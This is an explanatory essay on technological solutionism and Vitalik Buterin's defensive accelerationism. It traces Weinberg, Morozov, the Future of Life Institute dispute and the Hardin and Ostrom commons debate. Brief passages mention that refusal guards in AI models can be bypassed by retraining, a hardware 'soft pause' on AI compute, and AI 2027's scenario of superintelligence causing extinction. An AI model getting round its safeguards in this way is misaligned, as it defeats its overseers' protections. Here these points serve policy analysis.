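# Technological Solutionism and Defensive Accelerationism: Which AI Risks Can Defensive Technology Reach?

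## What are technological solutionism and defensive accelerationism?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for deciding which technologies people should build first. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay in which fear of powerful artificial intelligence plays a large part. He wants builders and funders to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and to prefer those that spread power rather than concentrate it. Technological solutionism is a critics' term for the habit of treating social or political problems as technical ones that a tool can solve, often without asking what the problem is.

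Both ideas bear on the risks of AI. Some of these risks look like engineering problems, such as a computer that an attacker can break into. Others look political because they concern who controls the strongest systems, and whether rival companies and states can hold back when doing so would lose them the lead. D/acc proposes technologies to build, and a critic of solutionism would ask which of these risks they can reduce. The argument over how far engineering can solve political problems is older than either term, and its modern form starts with a nuclear physicist in Tennessee.

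### The technical fix

Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. By the mid-1960s the American government was turning from reactors and rockets to poverty, decaying cities and race relations, and Weinberg thought federal laboratories could help. He coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, as Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, and published his case for the idea a year later.

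Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that a social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading a great many of them to behave differently. Engineering requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, he argued, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. Weinberg therefore asked how far engineers could reduce the need for persuasion. A technical fix, in his sense, is a technology that either removes a social problem without changing people's attitudes or changes the problem so that it is easier to resolve. His examples included safer cars, which save lives even when drivers stay careless, and the hydrogen bomb as a means of keeping the peace.

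Weinberg made the claim more cautiously than the phrase suggests. He conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and can replace one social problem with another, and that critics were right to call them temporary. "Technology will never replace social engineering", he wrote, by which he meant the laws, schooling and organisation that change what people are motivated to do. He thought technology could widen the choices and, above all, provide more time. He was bolder in his letters. In one that Johnston found, he pushed the idea "to its illogical end", in his words, and asked whether every social problem might have a cheap fix that would make the underlying human conflict irrelevant. Seven periodicals reprinted the essay over the following year, and critics soon attacked the idea as an unwise short cut.

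### How solutionism became a reproach

Over the following decades, "techno-fix" became almost an insult. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarus-born writer on technology and politics, then gave the complaint a new name and a different emphasis. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a May 2013 interview, he told Natasha Dow Schüll that he had been writing about a "silicon mentality" until he came across the word "solutionism" while reading about urban planning.

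In his book of that year, *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov accused Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs of recasting tangled social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He explicitly distinguished this charge from that of Weinberg's critics, who said that a quick technical remedy would fail on a complicated problem. Morozov granted that the remedy might well work, but objected that its makers had defined the problem by what the remedy could do.

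One of Morozov's examples was online university courses. By 2013 several start-ups were enrolling students by the hundreds of thousands, and one of them, Coursera, had students grade each other's work and averaged the marks of five peers. Such a course can deliver facts very cheaply. But if education means learning to think critically about a question, Morozov argued, the students have received something else that is also called education. He also warned that administrators who count graduates per dollar will choose the cheap version, and that support for slower and more demanding reforms will decline.

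Morozov also argues that the inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity technologists want to remove from politics and private life are often "virtues in disguise". A parliament, for example, reaches decisions slowly, largely because people with opposed interests have to hear and bargain with one another, so software that removed the delay would remove the bargaining too. Rosen's (2013) review of the book picks out the same theme, describing a quest for efficiency and certainty that would do away with friction and imperfection.

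The Dutch contact-tracing app Coronamelder is a clear example of a tool in search of a problem. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) traces its history. When the government announced the app in April 2020, municipal health workers could no longer keep up with tracing the contacts of people infected with Covid-19, and ministers said it would support them. The app that came out that autumn did nothing to lighten their load, and officials now described its purpose as finding contacts faster and more completely than human tracers could. They had kept the plan for a smartphone app and rewritten the problem to match it. Siffels and Sharon call the staffing shortage, which the app was no longer meant to address, an "orphan problem". They also argue, as Morozov does not, that people always construct public problems through argument and negotiation, so the fair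 question is whether they did it carefully, with open deliberation and a look at the alternatives.

Morozov also told Schüll that he objects to apps that regulate users where laws could regulate industries, because citizens then take on a burden that the wider system has created. He relies on a similar fix himself, locking his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer so that he can write. He conceded that the safe, which he compared to "a gated community at the level of my self", changes nothing about the companies that made it necessary.

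Morozov agrees that many of the problems solutionists take up, such as climate change and obesity, are real and need immediate action. But the term "solutionism" spread faster than his qualifications, and it is still widely used. Pajot (2025), writing for the French institute Ifri, describes techno-solutionism as the common foundation of most of the elite who run the largest technology companies.

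Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, think that the word "techno-solutionism" now conveys more contempt than meaning. They try to define it and "techno-fix" in ways that people with different politics could accept. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem that makes only minimal use of political power or economic incentives to change how individuals behave, and that leaves social norms alone. Such a fix tends to preserve existing arrangements. Electric cars, for example, cut exhaust fumes while people keep driving. Techno-solutionism is a more ambitious outlook, based on great optimism about what science and engineering can do. It tends to unsettle existing arrangements because it typically aims to change norms and habits to create a better society, as in a scheme to measure and manage a whole city through data.

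Neither label settles whether a proposal is good. On these definitions, a critic who shows that a plan is solutionist must still explain what is wrong with it. Sætra and Selinger also warn that a diagnosis that looks mistaken may be a creative one the critic has not yet understood. This approach is a sound guard against lazy dismissal, but it works less well for the Dutch app. The officials changed the diagnosis after they had chosen the solution, and a wholly neutral definition does not treat that as a fault. The most useful definition of solutionism therefore keeps Morozov's point but drops his scorn. Solutionism would then mean the mistake of applying technology to a social problem without asking what the problem is, who says so, and what else might be done about it.

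### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Buterin comes from the world that Morozov was criticising, or one close to it. Fortune (2023) reported that he was nineteen when he created Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep together without a central owner). He published his essay on 27 November 2023, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen issued a "techno-optimist manifesto" in praise of technology and markets. Around the same time, a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was calling for faster technological progress in general.

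Buterin agrees with much of this. He points to a century of rising life expectancy and thinks that delaying useful technology by even a decade does great harm. Unlike the accelerationists, he holds that the direction of progress matters as well as its amount, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not steer it the right way. He also distrusts many of the proposed remedies for dangerous AI, because they involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. His example was OpenAI's board, five people acting on information they would not share, who that same month had tried and failed to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

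The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Differential technology development, an idea from the effective altruist movement, means speeding up some technologies relative to others, so that protective ones arrive before the dangers they protect against. In *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later, Buterin (2025) explains why he wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together. In his view, without the preference for defence, the world stays close to catastrophe, or someone becomes everyone's permanent protector. Without decentralisation, central authorities become a source of danger; he cites the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people forgo large benefits while whoever quietly keeps developing the technology gains the advantage.

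The argument rests on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend in a given field at a given time. Buterin claims that free societies do better where defence is easy, because small communities can stay independent without a powerful protector. He thinks Switzerland, which hands much of its power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, survived among stronger neighbours partly because mountains are hard to invade. He says much the same of Zomia, an upland region whose peoples, according to the scholar James C. Scott, kept clear of state rule. His counter-example is the open steppe of Eurasia, as he argues that where defence is hard, people fight until the strongest of them rules the rest.

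Buterin picked these examples himself, and they would not carry much weight as history. He gives Swiss political skill part of the credit. Medieval castles are an awkward case for him because they were excellent defences, yet the lords who owned them dominated everyone nearby. He replies that he wants defence as in Switzerland and Zomia, not as under feudalism. This makes his claim narrower and more plausible, because who holds the defence now matters as much as how strong it is. He also grants that technologies can be sorted only roughly into offensive and defensive ones. Nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power favours neither side, and the same invention may play different roles over different periods.

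Weinberg had the same idea in 1966. He thought the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb was unstable, partly because an aggressor still had such a large advantage, and he proposed civil defence to reduce that advantage. He assumed a government would run it. Buterin adds the requirement that protection should not depend on giving the authorities more power.

### Four domains, and a pandemic in 2042

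Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains, including physical and biological defence. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks sturdy infrastructure is more underrated, such as Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence includes vaccines, rapid tests and cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of airborne diseases, even unidentified ones.

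The remaining domains concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is. In cyber defence they agree easily, since hardly anyone sides with a hacker who empties a stranger's account. One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything more. A person could prove that she is a citizen of a certain country, for example, without showing which citizen she is. In info defence the parties dispute who is deceiving whom. Here he admires Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that attaches users' corrections to posts and favours notes approved by people across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular. He admits that "defence" is a strained word for some of these tools. One of them, pol.is, helps a divided community find points on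 which its factions agree, and there may be no attacker in that case.

His 2025 essay shows the parts working together in a short story set in 2042. A new virus may have reached your city. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of public data stopped two earlier outbreaks, but this time prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 per cent. Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday, and owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that detects it. Open instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing special and rely on filtered air. About 60 per cent put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to bring transmission below one new infection per case. Two months later the disease has gone, though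 simulations suggest it might have been five times worse than Covid-19.

### Public goods and coordination problems

The story appeals to Buterin largely because no government compels anyone in it. It still depends on people having installed the filters and paid for vaccine research that anyone may copy, and on three in five people cooperating when a device beeps.

The filters and the open vaccine provide what economists call a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it and so tends to be underfunded. A shopkeeper who cleans the air protects the customers and also the people those customers would have infected later that day, who pay the shopkeeper nothing. Left to themselves, shopkeepers will buy less filtration than the city as a whole wants. Buterin accepts that this problem is especially severe for d/acc, because a programme that avoids central points of control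 gives up many of the usual ways to charge for a product. In January 2025 he noted that in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, companies kept the leading projects proprietary. He therefore counts new ways of funding public goods as part of the programme.

Underfunding of this kind is a coordination problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Weinberg gave the example of smog in Los Angeles. Every driver gains by driving, everyone breathes the smog, and one driver staying home does not clear the air. He hoped that cheap nuclear energy would one day power electric cars. If it did, drivers would not need to agree on anything, because they could act in their own interest without causing smog. This kind of fix removes the coordination problem.

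Other cases offer no such exit. Buterin describes one when he objects to slowing technology down, since a promise to hold back does little for those who keep it if a rival can secretly break it. The environmental successes he cites in 2023 did not come from inventions alone. He writes that the ozone layer is recovering because people acted through international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund them. He concludes that one generation of technology can often repair the damage done by the last, if people deliberately work together to make that happen.

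## What is the charge, and do d/acc's own texts bear it out?

Few critics of d/acc use the word solutionism. The charge has to be put together from premises held by different people, including Buterin.

1. D/acc relies mainly on new technology to make the world safer.
2. Many of the dangers of AI come from incentives, rivalry and unequal power.
3. Defensive tools leave those causes in place.
4. Work on tools displaces political remedies.
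5. So d/acc cannot deliver the safety it promises.

Buterin himself holds the second premise, as his doubts about the profit motive suggest. In the later *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) named "military-adjacent actors" as the main source of risk and warned that American laboratories become more dangerous when they believe they must race China. *AI 2027* is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads by 2030 to either utopia or human extinction.

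The third premise is close to Sætra and Selinger's definition of a techno-fix, a remedy that makes little use of power or incentives to change behaviour. An AI-specific version comes from the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who try to prevent disasters from advanced systems. Buterin calls it the most compelling argument against his first essay. With half a century to spare, these critics say, the world could build all the defences he wants. But they argue that human-level general AI may be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that, so defences alone would arrive too late and the world must also "slow down the bad".

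The fourth premise comes from Morozov, who warned that cheap online courses would draw support away from slower reforms, though he wrote this a decade before d/acc existed.

The conclusion does not follow from the third premise alone. In Weinberg's example, safer cars saved lives without making drivers more careful. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to add either that the untouched cause will keep producing new attacks until a defence fails, or the fourth premise, that building tools uses up effort that might have dealt with the cause.

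The charge also depends on how strong a claim the critic thinks d/acc makes for technology. The critic may mean that d/acc treats technology as enough, so that once people have built the right defences, AI is safe without new laws or agreements. A more moderate charge is that d/acc gives technology priority, either by putting it first in money and attention or by treating it as the lasting answer that politics merely supports. Or the critic may mean that d/acc replaces politics with technology, preferring a tool to a law wherever a tool will work. Someone could have this preference while admitting that tools will not work everywhere, so this charge has to be tested separately from the first. All three charges bear on premise 1, which should be tested against Buterin's own writing.

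### Tools in place of coercion

The case for the charge begins with Gitcoin Grants, a programme that supports projects around Ethereum. It matches donations using a formula called quadratic funding, which gives many small gifts more matching money than one large gift. In the fourth round, some of the biggest recipients were Twitter influencers, and a minor scandal followed. Buterin decided that the formula let donors signal that something was a public good but never that it was a public bad. In an extreme case, it would fund both sides of a war. At his suggestion, the fifth round let people pay a dollar to take money away from a project, and many participants hated it.

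He concluded from this that groups without a central authority find it very hard to decide whom to penalise, which is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a board. Often, he wrote, the best answer is to put up with the offender. Where that is unrealistic, he looked to defensive technology. He argued that if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy or use "shady international diplomatic tactics" against each hacker. If people have good tools for blocking abuse, spotting scams and checking claims, they have less reason to fight over censorship. If vaccines come quickly, nobody needs to go after people for spreading a disease. Elsewhere in the essay he hoped for public health without mandates, as in his later story of 2042.

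These passages are the best evidence that d/acc offers tools in place of politics. Each starts from a hard collective decision about whom to restrain and proposes a technology that makes the decision less pressing, which is very close to Weinberg's definition of a technical fix. Morozov's complaint about apps that regulate users where laws could regulate industries fits the blocking tools well, since they leave a platform's business alone and make the person receiving the abuse do the work. It fits clean indoor air much less well, because the building's owner does the work and the people inside need do nothing.

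But in every one of these examples, the politics Buterin wants less of is a government or a crowd using force against individuals. He proposes no similar replacement for laws on companies or treaties between states. He also says the approach has limits, since nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

Buterin does not claim that technology is enough. After describing his defensive technologies, he says that they do not yet address "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. He had run polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather see a single body hold a monopoly on highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see everyone wait ten years. Delay won in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small and came from people who follow such debates online, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.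 Buterin took them as a warning to regulators whose licensing schemes would leave AI to a few firms. He asked whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular.

He put that only as a question. He again recommended building, starting with tools that strengthen human thinking instead of replacing it and leading in time to direct links between brains and computers. One of his reasons was that this "gives developers something to do", whereas the AI safety movement mostly told them to stop. This supports the charge of priority, because he was choosing a message partly for its appeal to people who build things, and a campaign for a treaty has less to offer them.

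Yet the same essay credits politics with the recovery of the ozone layer and with cheap solar power. Buterin draws a similar lesson from his own industry. Ethereum is safer when its participants run several independent versions of the software, and one version, Prysm, once had a share above 70 per cent. He writes that the share fell below 45 per cent because people organised to reduce it, and that the market would not have done so by itself. He also tells libertarian readers that d/acc accepts government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

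Two days after Buterin's essay appeared, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, described it as a synthesis of ideas that people often think are in tension, and as more than a call to stop, go faster or maximise profit.

### Stopgaps and a treaty

Critics concerned about AI safety changed what Buterin proposed. In January 2025 he conceded that his first essay had no specific strategy for slowing dangerous work, only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the danger perhaps five years away.

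Buterin approached the question warily. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train. He had disagreed with those who called it a threat to open-source software, because the threshold covered only the largest models. In hindsight he thought the bill was too closely tailored to its time, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected any government to exempt its own military, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe.

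He nevertheless backed legal liability for the harm that AI causes. If that was too weak, he would support a soft pause, a hardware mechanism able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He argued that the pause should bind everyone equally, and rejected the alternative in which the United States races to a decisive lead and then imposes terms on China.

These proposals show that Buterin does not think technology suffices, but he treats them as secondary to it. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. They buy time for something more stable, which in his account is d/acc technology. He values liability partly because it would push companies and others to install these defences. He writes that slowing technology in general can succeed for a while, as nuclear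 non-proliferation has so far, but "cannot work forever".

A critic who objects that d/acc puts politics second should therefore say in what sense. Buterin would use the pause first in an emergency. He ranks politics second because he expects political measures not to last as long as defensive technology, a prediction that depends on hardware. If dangerous abilities spread quickly to cheap machines, a treaty on large data centres will fail regardless of who supports it, and a critic of solutionism will need a lasting answer as much as he does. If those abilities continue to require expensive hardware, his reason for calling the political measures temporary is much weaker.

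By July, Buterin was giving politics a larger role. He wrote that slowing superintelligence was "still good" because AI that powerful would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He thought the least intrusive and most robust way to slow it was probably some form of treaty on the most advanced hardware. He expected armed forces to press for exemptions and insisted that they must not get them. He was also glad that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States had failed, and he supported rules that would make laboratories more open about their work.

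His case for the defences themselves now had a political condition. They would protect the world from a hostile AI only if local authorities ran physical security, including protection against pandemics and drones, and if the most powerful system did not control all of those authorities. He thought this could go either way. "Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", he wrote, referring to the American data-analysis contractor, or they could choose open technology developed locally. Officials and voters make that choice, within their budgets, and better equipment will not settle it.

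Six months later, Buterin published an essay that paired d/acc with a proposal to "mandate more diffusion", according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. The mandate would force the sharing of technology so that power does not gather in a few hands. His remedy here for unequal power, one of the causes that d/acc leaves alone according to premise 3, is a legal mandate rather than a defensive tool.

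### The quarrel with the Future of Life Institute

If Buterin accepts treaties and mandates, it is harder to see why he fell out with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks and campaigns for limits on AI. It is known for its open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Two years earlier, the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin half of the supply as a publicity stunt, and he gave part of it to the institute. He expected the institute to sell perhaps $10 million to $25 million worth, but it raised about $500 million.

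In a long post on X on 13 March 2026, Vitalik Buterin wrote that his gift to the Future of Life Institute did not mean he endorsed its policies, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes the post most fully. Buterin recalled that when the institute approached him, its roadmap covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work for peace and on helping people find the truth when others are trying to deceive them. He wrote that it had since turned towards large-scale political and cultural campaigning. He feared that coordinated political action with so much money behind it could, even unintentionally, solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile".

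His example was the institute's approach to biological risk, which he described as putting guards into AI models and biological synthesis machines so that they refuse to make anything dangerous. People can get round such guards, for instance by retraining the model. He argued that a movement relying entirely on them will be tempted to ban open-source AI, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. This strategy backfires, he said, because it will "make the rest of the world your enemy". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* also reports his worry that a struggle between governments and corporations for control of the technology could set off a global backlash.

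This is weaker evidence for the charge than it first appears. The donor paid for a programme of work on several dangers and objected when the recipient took up politics. But the guards he criticises are themselves a technical fix, and he objects to them much as Weinberg's critics would have, on the ground that a quick device will fail against determined people. He also praised a plainly political document that the institute supports, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as a good way forward because it brings people together around keeping humans in charge.

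The institute has a good case of its own. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre stated its political position that September, when world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, and added that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". If time is as short as that implies, persuading governments is the practical work. A legislature or a group of states can forbid a laboratory to train its next model, which an air filter or a secure chip in somebody else's computer cannot do. Buterin had found a similar objection the most compelling the year before, and it had led him to favour a hardware treaty. Governments rarely sign such treaties unless pressed, and pressing them takes money and organisation.

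The Declaration also lists the concentration of power through AI among the dangers it opposes, which is evidence that the institute is not indifferent to authoritarian outcomes. Buterin's account of the institute's change of direction is partly right. The institute still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons as areas of work alongside AI, and it still makes grants. But of the four recent projects featured on its website, it files three under communications, and the fourth is an AI safety index.

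The remaining disagreement is about method. Buterin wants a treaty but distrusts the kind of campaign most likely to produce one, and the March post does little to explain how else governments would come to sign. The institute has to show that a campaign backed by hundreds of millions of dollars will not lead to the narrow control its own Declaration warns against. Both worries have some merit, and neither side proposes to leave politics out.

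### A test for political methods

Buterin set out the principle behind his distrust later that year. In November Scott Alexander, an essayist who had worked on *AI 2027*, attacked SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Under SURA, employees who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign at once and explain their fears to the media and governments. Alexander preferred to keep room for "Plan C", in which the more safety-minded companies build dangerous AI before their rivals do and use the lead to make it safe.

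Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answered with one of Alexander's own older ideas, the distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which serve people better when they are in the right, and symmetric ones, such as violence and emotional rhetoric, which serve anyone. Buterin's moral rule is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he thinks Plan C breaks it. He says he has only "medium confidence" in any of this.

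The distinction is close to the one Buterin applies to technology. In January 2025 he asked for tools that are "naturally more effective when used to build and to protect" than to destroy. On this reading, his objections to the institute and to Plan C have the same basis, because a well-funded campaign or a decisive lead works just as well for people with bad aims. He still sees a need for politics, since SURA is itself a political act, and EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he offered it as one option for worried employees.

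His positive proposals in the same debate come closest to a call for international oversight. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes them as a combination of public access to models, defences spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and "cross-border oversight". That last phrase is the reporter's summary. The article quotes nothing from Buterin to support it, and the phrase doesn't specify who would oversee whom. The earlier EconoTimes article describes a more definite proposal, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, among several jurisdictions, so that no single organisation could easily hold the complete set. The diplomacy sounds harder than the engineering, because several governments would have to agree to keep their parts and not secretly pool them. He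 also complained that the large laboratories' plans for sharing the gains from AI concentrate on their own countries and give nobody else an enforceable claim, which would require law.

Even Alexander agrees with Buterin on the best outcome. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice has always been a mutual pause that includes governments. Buterin has least to offer on how the parties would reach one. His essays name vaccine projects, operating systems and funding formulas, and he worked out how often the chips in a soft pause would need a signature. He gives the treaty of July 2025 a few sentences, most of them about what it should cover. Premise 1 is right about where most of his detail and effort go, though he no longer thinks, if he ever did, that technology would be enough.

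## When does a technical fix solve a social problem?

Buterin's air filters and blocking tools are technical fixes in Weinberg's sense, but that alone does not count against them. Some technical fixes work extremely well and others have disappointed people for generations, so a funder needs to tell them apart before spending years on the wrong one.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

In *Three rules for technological fixes* (Nature, December 2008), Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia, proposed a way to tell when a technical fix will solve a social problem. They compared two widely shared and well-studied goals, protecting children from disease and teaching them to read. Vaccines have transformed disease prevention. In reading, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz and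 Nelson saw no method that had stayed dominant and no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century.

Sarewitz and Nelson's rule about causes is that the technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine prepares the immune system to block the disease, and it does this much the same in a badly run clinic as in a good one. They noted that vaccination succeeds in the United States despite a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading scheme contains much less of what makes a child literate. The rest depends on the teacher, the class and the home, so a scheme that works in one school may fail in another.

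Their rule about measurement is that people must be able to judge the results by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. Pielke gives the figures for polio in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*. The United States had almost 58,000 cases and more than 3,000 deaths in a single year in the early 1950s, and no cases in 2000. Results this plain let doctors, parents, insurers and school districts work together without agreeing on much else. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition from the start, but it has not stopped their long-term advance.

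The remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technique that already works. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with folk wisdom and trial and error, and researchers have been refining it ever since. Sarewitz and Nelson would still let governments fund proposals that break the rules, but as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, argues that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard technique to improve. The paper still recommends the rules for screening out unpromising routes. It proposes that experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, with a zero on any rule making the total zero.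 This would probably have ruled out Volta's battery, but it is sensible for someone choosing a defence that has to work by a certain date, because excellent measurements cannot make up for a missing mechanism.

Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change and, according to Hill's blog post, also called *Three rules for technological fixes*, concluded that research should favor machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air over low-carbon energy. The reasoning is easy to follow, since such a machine removes the gas that causes the warming and anyone can measure how much it collects. But their conclusion has not held up well. The Orca plant in Iceland, which its promoters called the largest in the world, captured only about 4,000 tons a year at $600 to $1,000 a ton, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Reduction Plans Rely on Tech That Doesn't Exist*. Microsoft alone emitted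 nearly 14 million tons in 2021, which would have taken about 3,500 Orcas to remove. Noema's *The inconvenient truth about carbon capture* estimated that air capture would become cheap in 2077 if it followed solar power's timetable.

Solar power did far better in the meantime because a household that buys a solar panel gets electricity, while someone who pays to bury a ton of carbon dioxide gets only a tiny share of a benefit that goes to the whole world. The rules help to predict whether a tool can be made to work, but not who has a reason to use it.

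### Problems with "no technical solution"

An older argument starts from people's reasons for acting and concludes that some problems have no technical solution. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Scientific American, 1964), Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, formerly the Pentagon's chief scientist, observed that America's military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while its security had shrunk. A Soviet attack would have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the late 1950s and around 100 million by 1964. The Soviet Union's position was even worse.

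Wiesner and York wrote, "It is our considered professional judgment that this dilemma has no technical solution", and warned that if the great powers kept looking to "science and technology only", they would make matters worse. But they were optimistic that a solution existed, and thought the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in space was the first step towards it. The total yield of all nuclear explosions had been doubling every three years, and it levelled off in the treaty's first year. They also argued that missile defences would fail because of how an opponent would respond.

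The American biologist Garrett Hardin generalized their phrase, arguing in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that some problems have no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values or morals. His example was noughts and crosses, where no technique can beat an opponent who understands the game. A player could win only by abandoning the game, for example by hitting the opponent or falsifying the score.

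Hardin's main example was a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Hardin only outlined the calculation, so suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow is worth 100 to its owner but does 300 of damage, shared equally. The owner gains 100 and bears 30 of the damage, for a net gain of 70, while the village as a whole loses 200. The other herdsmen have the same incentive, but if all ten add a cow, each gains 100, bears 300 of the damage and ends up 200 worse off.

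Hardin argued that better grass would not save the herders, because they would add cows until they had ruined that too. Appeals to conscience would not work either, since they reward whoever ignores them. His answer was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules such as taxes, parking fines and laws against robbing banks, which people accept because the alternative is worse. He applied this argument to population growth and concluded that people would have to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked.

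The argument is sound as long as the technology doesn't change the herdsman's payoffs. Suppose someone invents a cheap stall in which a cow can live without touching the pasture, and a cow kept there earns its owner 80. Grazing it would earn only 70, so every herdsman builds a stall and the village needs no rule. Weinberg hoped electric cars would work this way in Los Angeles. If the stall earns only 50, the herdsmen will keep grazing unless they agree on a rule. But a ban on grazing extra cows would now cost each of them 20 instead of 70, so they would find it much easier to agree on one. A technology can therefore help with a coordination problem even when it cannot remove it, and Hardin's definition does not allow for this middle case.

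Hardin also underestimated the herdsmen's ability to cooperate. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared a Nobel prize for her work on commons, spent much of her career studying people who had avoided the tragedy he described. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) concludes that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable". Hardin's model assumes that everyone is selfish and thinks only of the short run, but real users of a pasture or a fishery can talk to each other, watch each other and punish cheats. Groups have done so for thousands of years.

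Grasslands run across northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia, and the countries have managed them differently. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional system, in which groups hold the land and move between seasonal pastures. The Soviet Union and China set up state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the land among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture has deteriorated, compared with more than a third of the Chinese pasture and only a tenth of the Mongolian. Hardin's usual remedies, state control and private property, both did worse than the herders' own rules.

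A study of irrigation in Nepal bears more directly on technical fixes, because the government there built modern concrete and steel systems to replace farmers' dams of mud, stone and trees. Researchers compared how much of the land was in use over the year under 97 farmer-run systems and 21 government ones, with 100 per cent meaning one full season on all of it. At the far end of the canals, where water is scarcest, the farmers' systems reached 237 per cent and the government's 182. Modern equipment was associated with less water there even after the researchers allowed for the size and slope of the system. Farmers may have chosen easier sites in ways the study could not measure, but the case of Chiregad suggests another cause. Engineers there replaced five working systems without learning the farmers' rules for sharing water and upkeep, and the new canal never reliably supplied more than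 two of the villages.

Ostrom and colleagues warn that global problems are harder than local ones. They involve far more people, who share fewer assumptions. Conditions change before anyone can learn from mistakes, and a treaty binds only the governments that choose to join, so each can hold out for special terms. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, add that local arrangements that have lasted centuries often fail when change is rapid. Frontier developers are few and know each other well, which should help them agree on rules, but their field changes very quickly and they keep much of their work secret.

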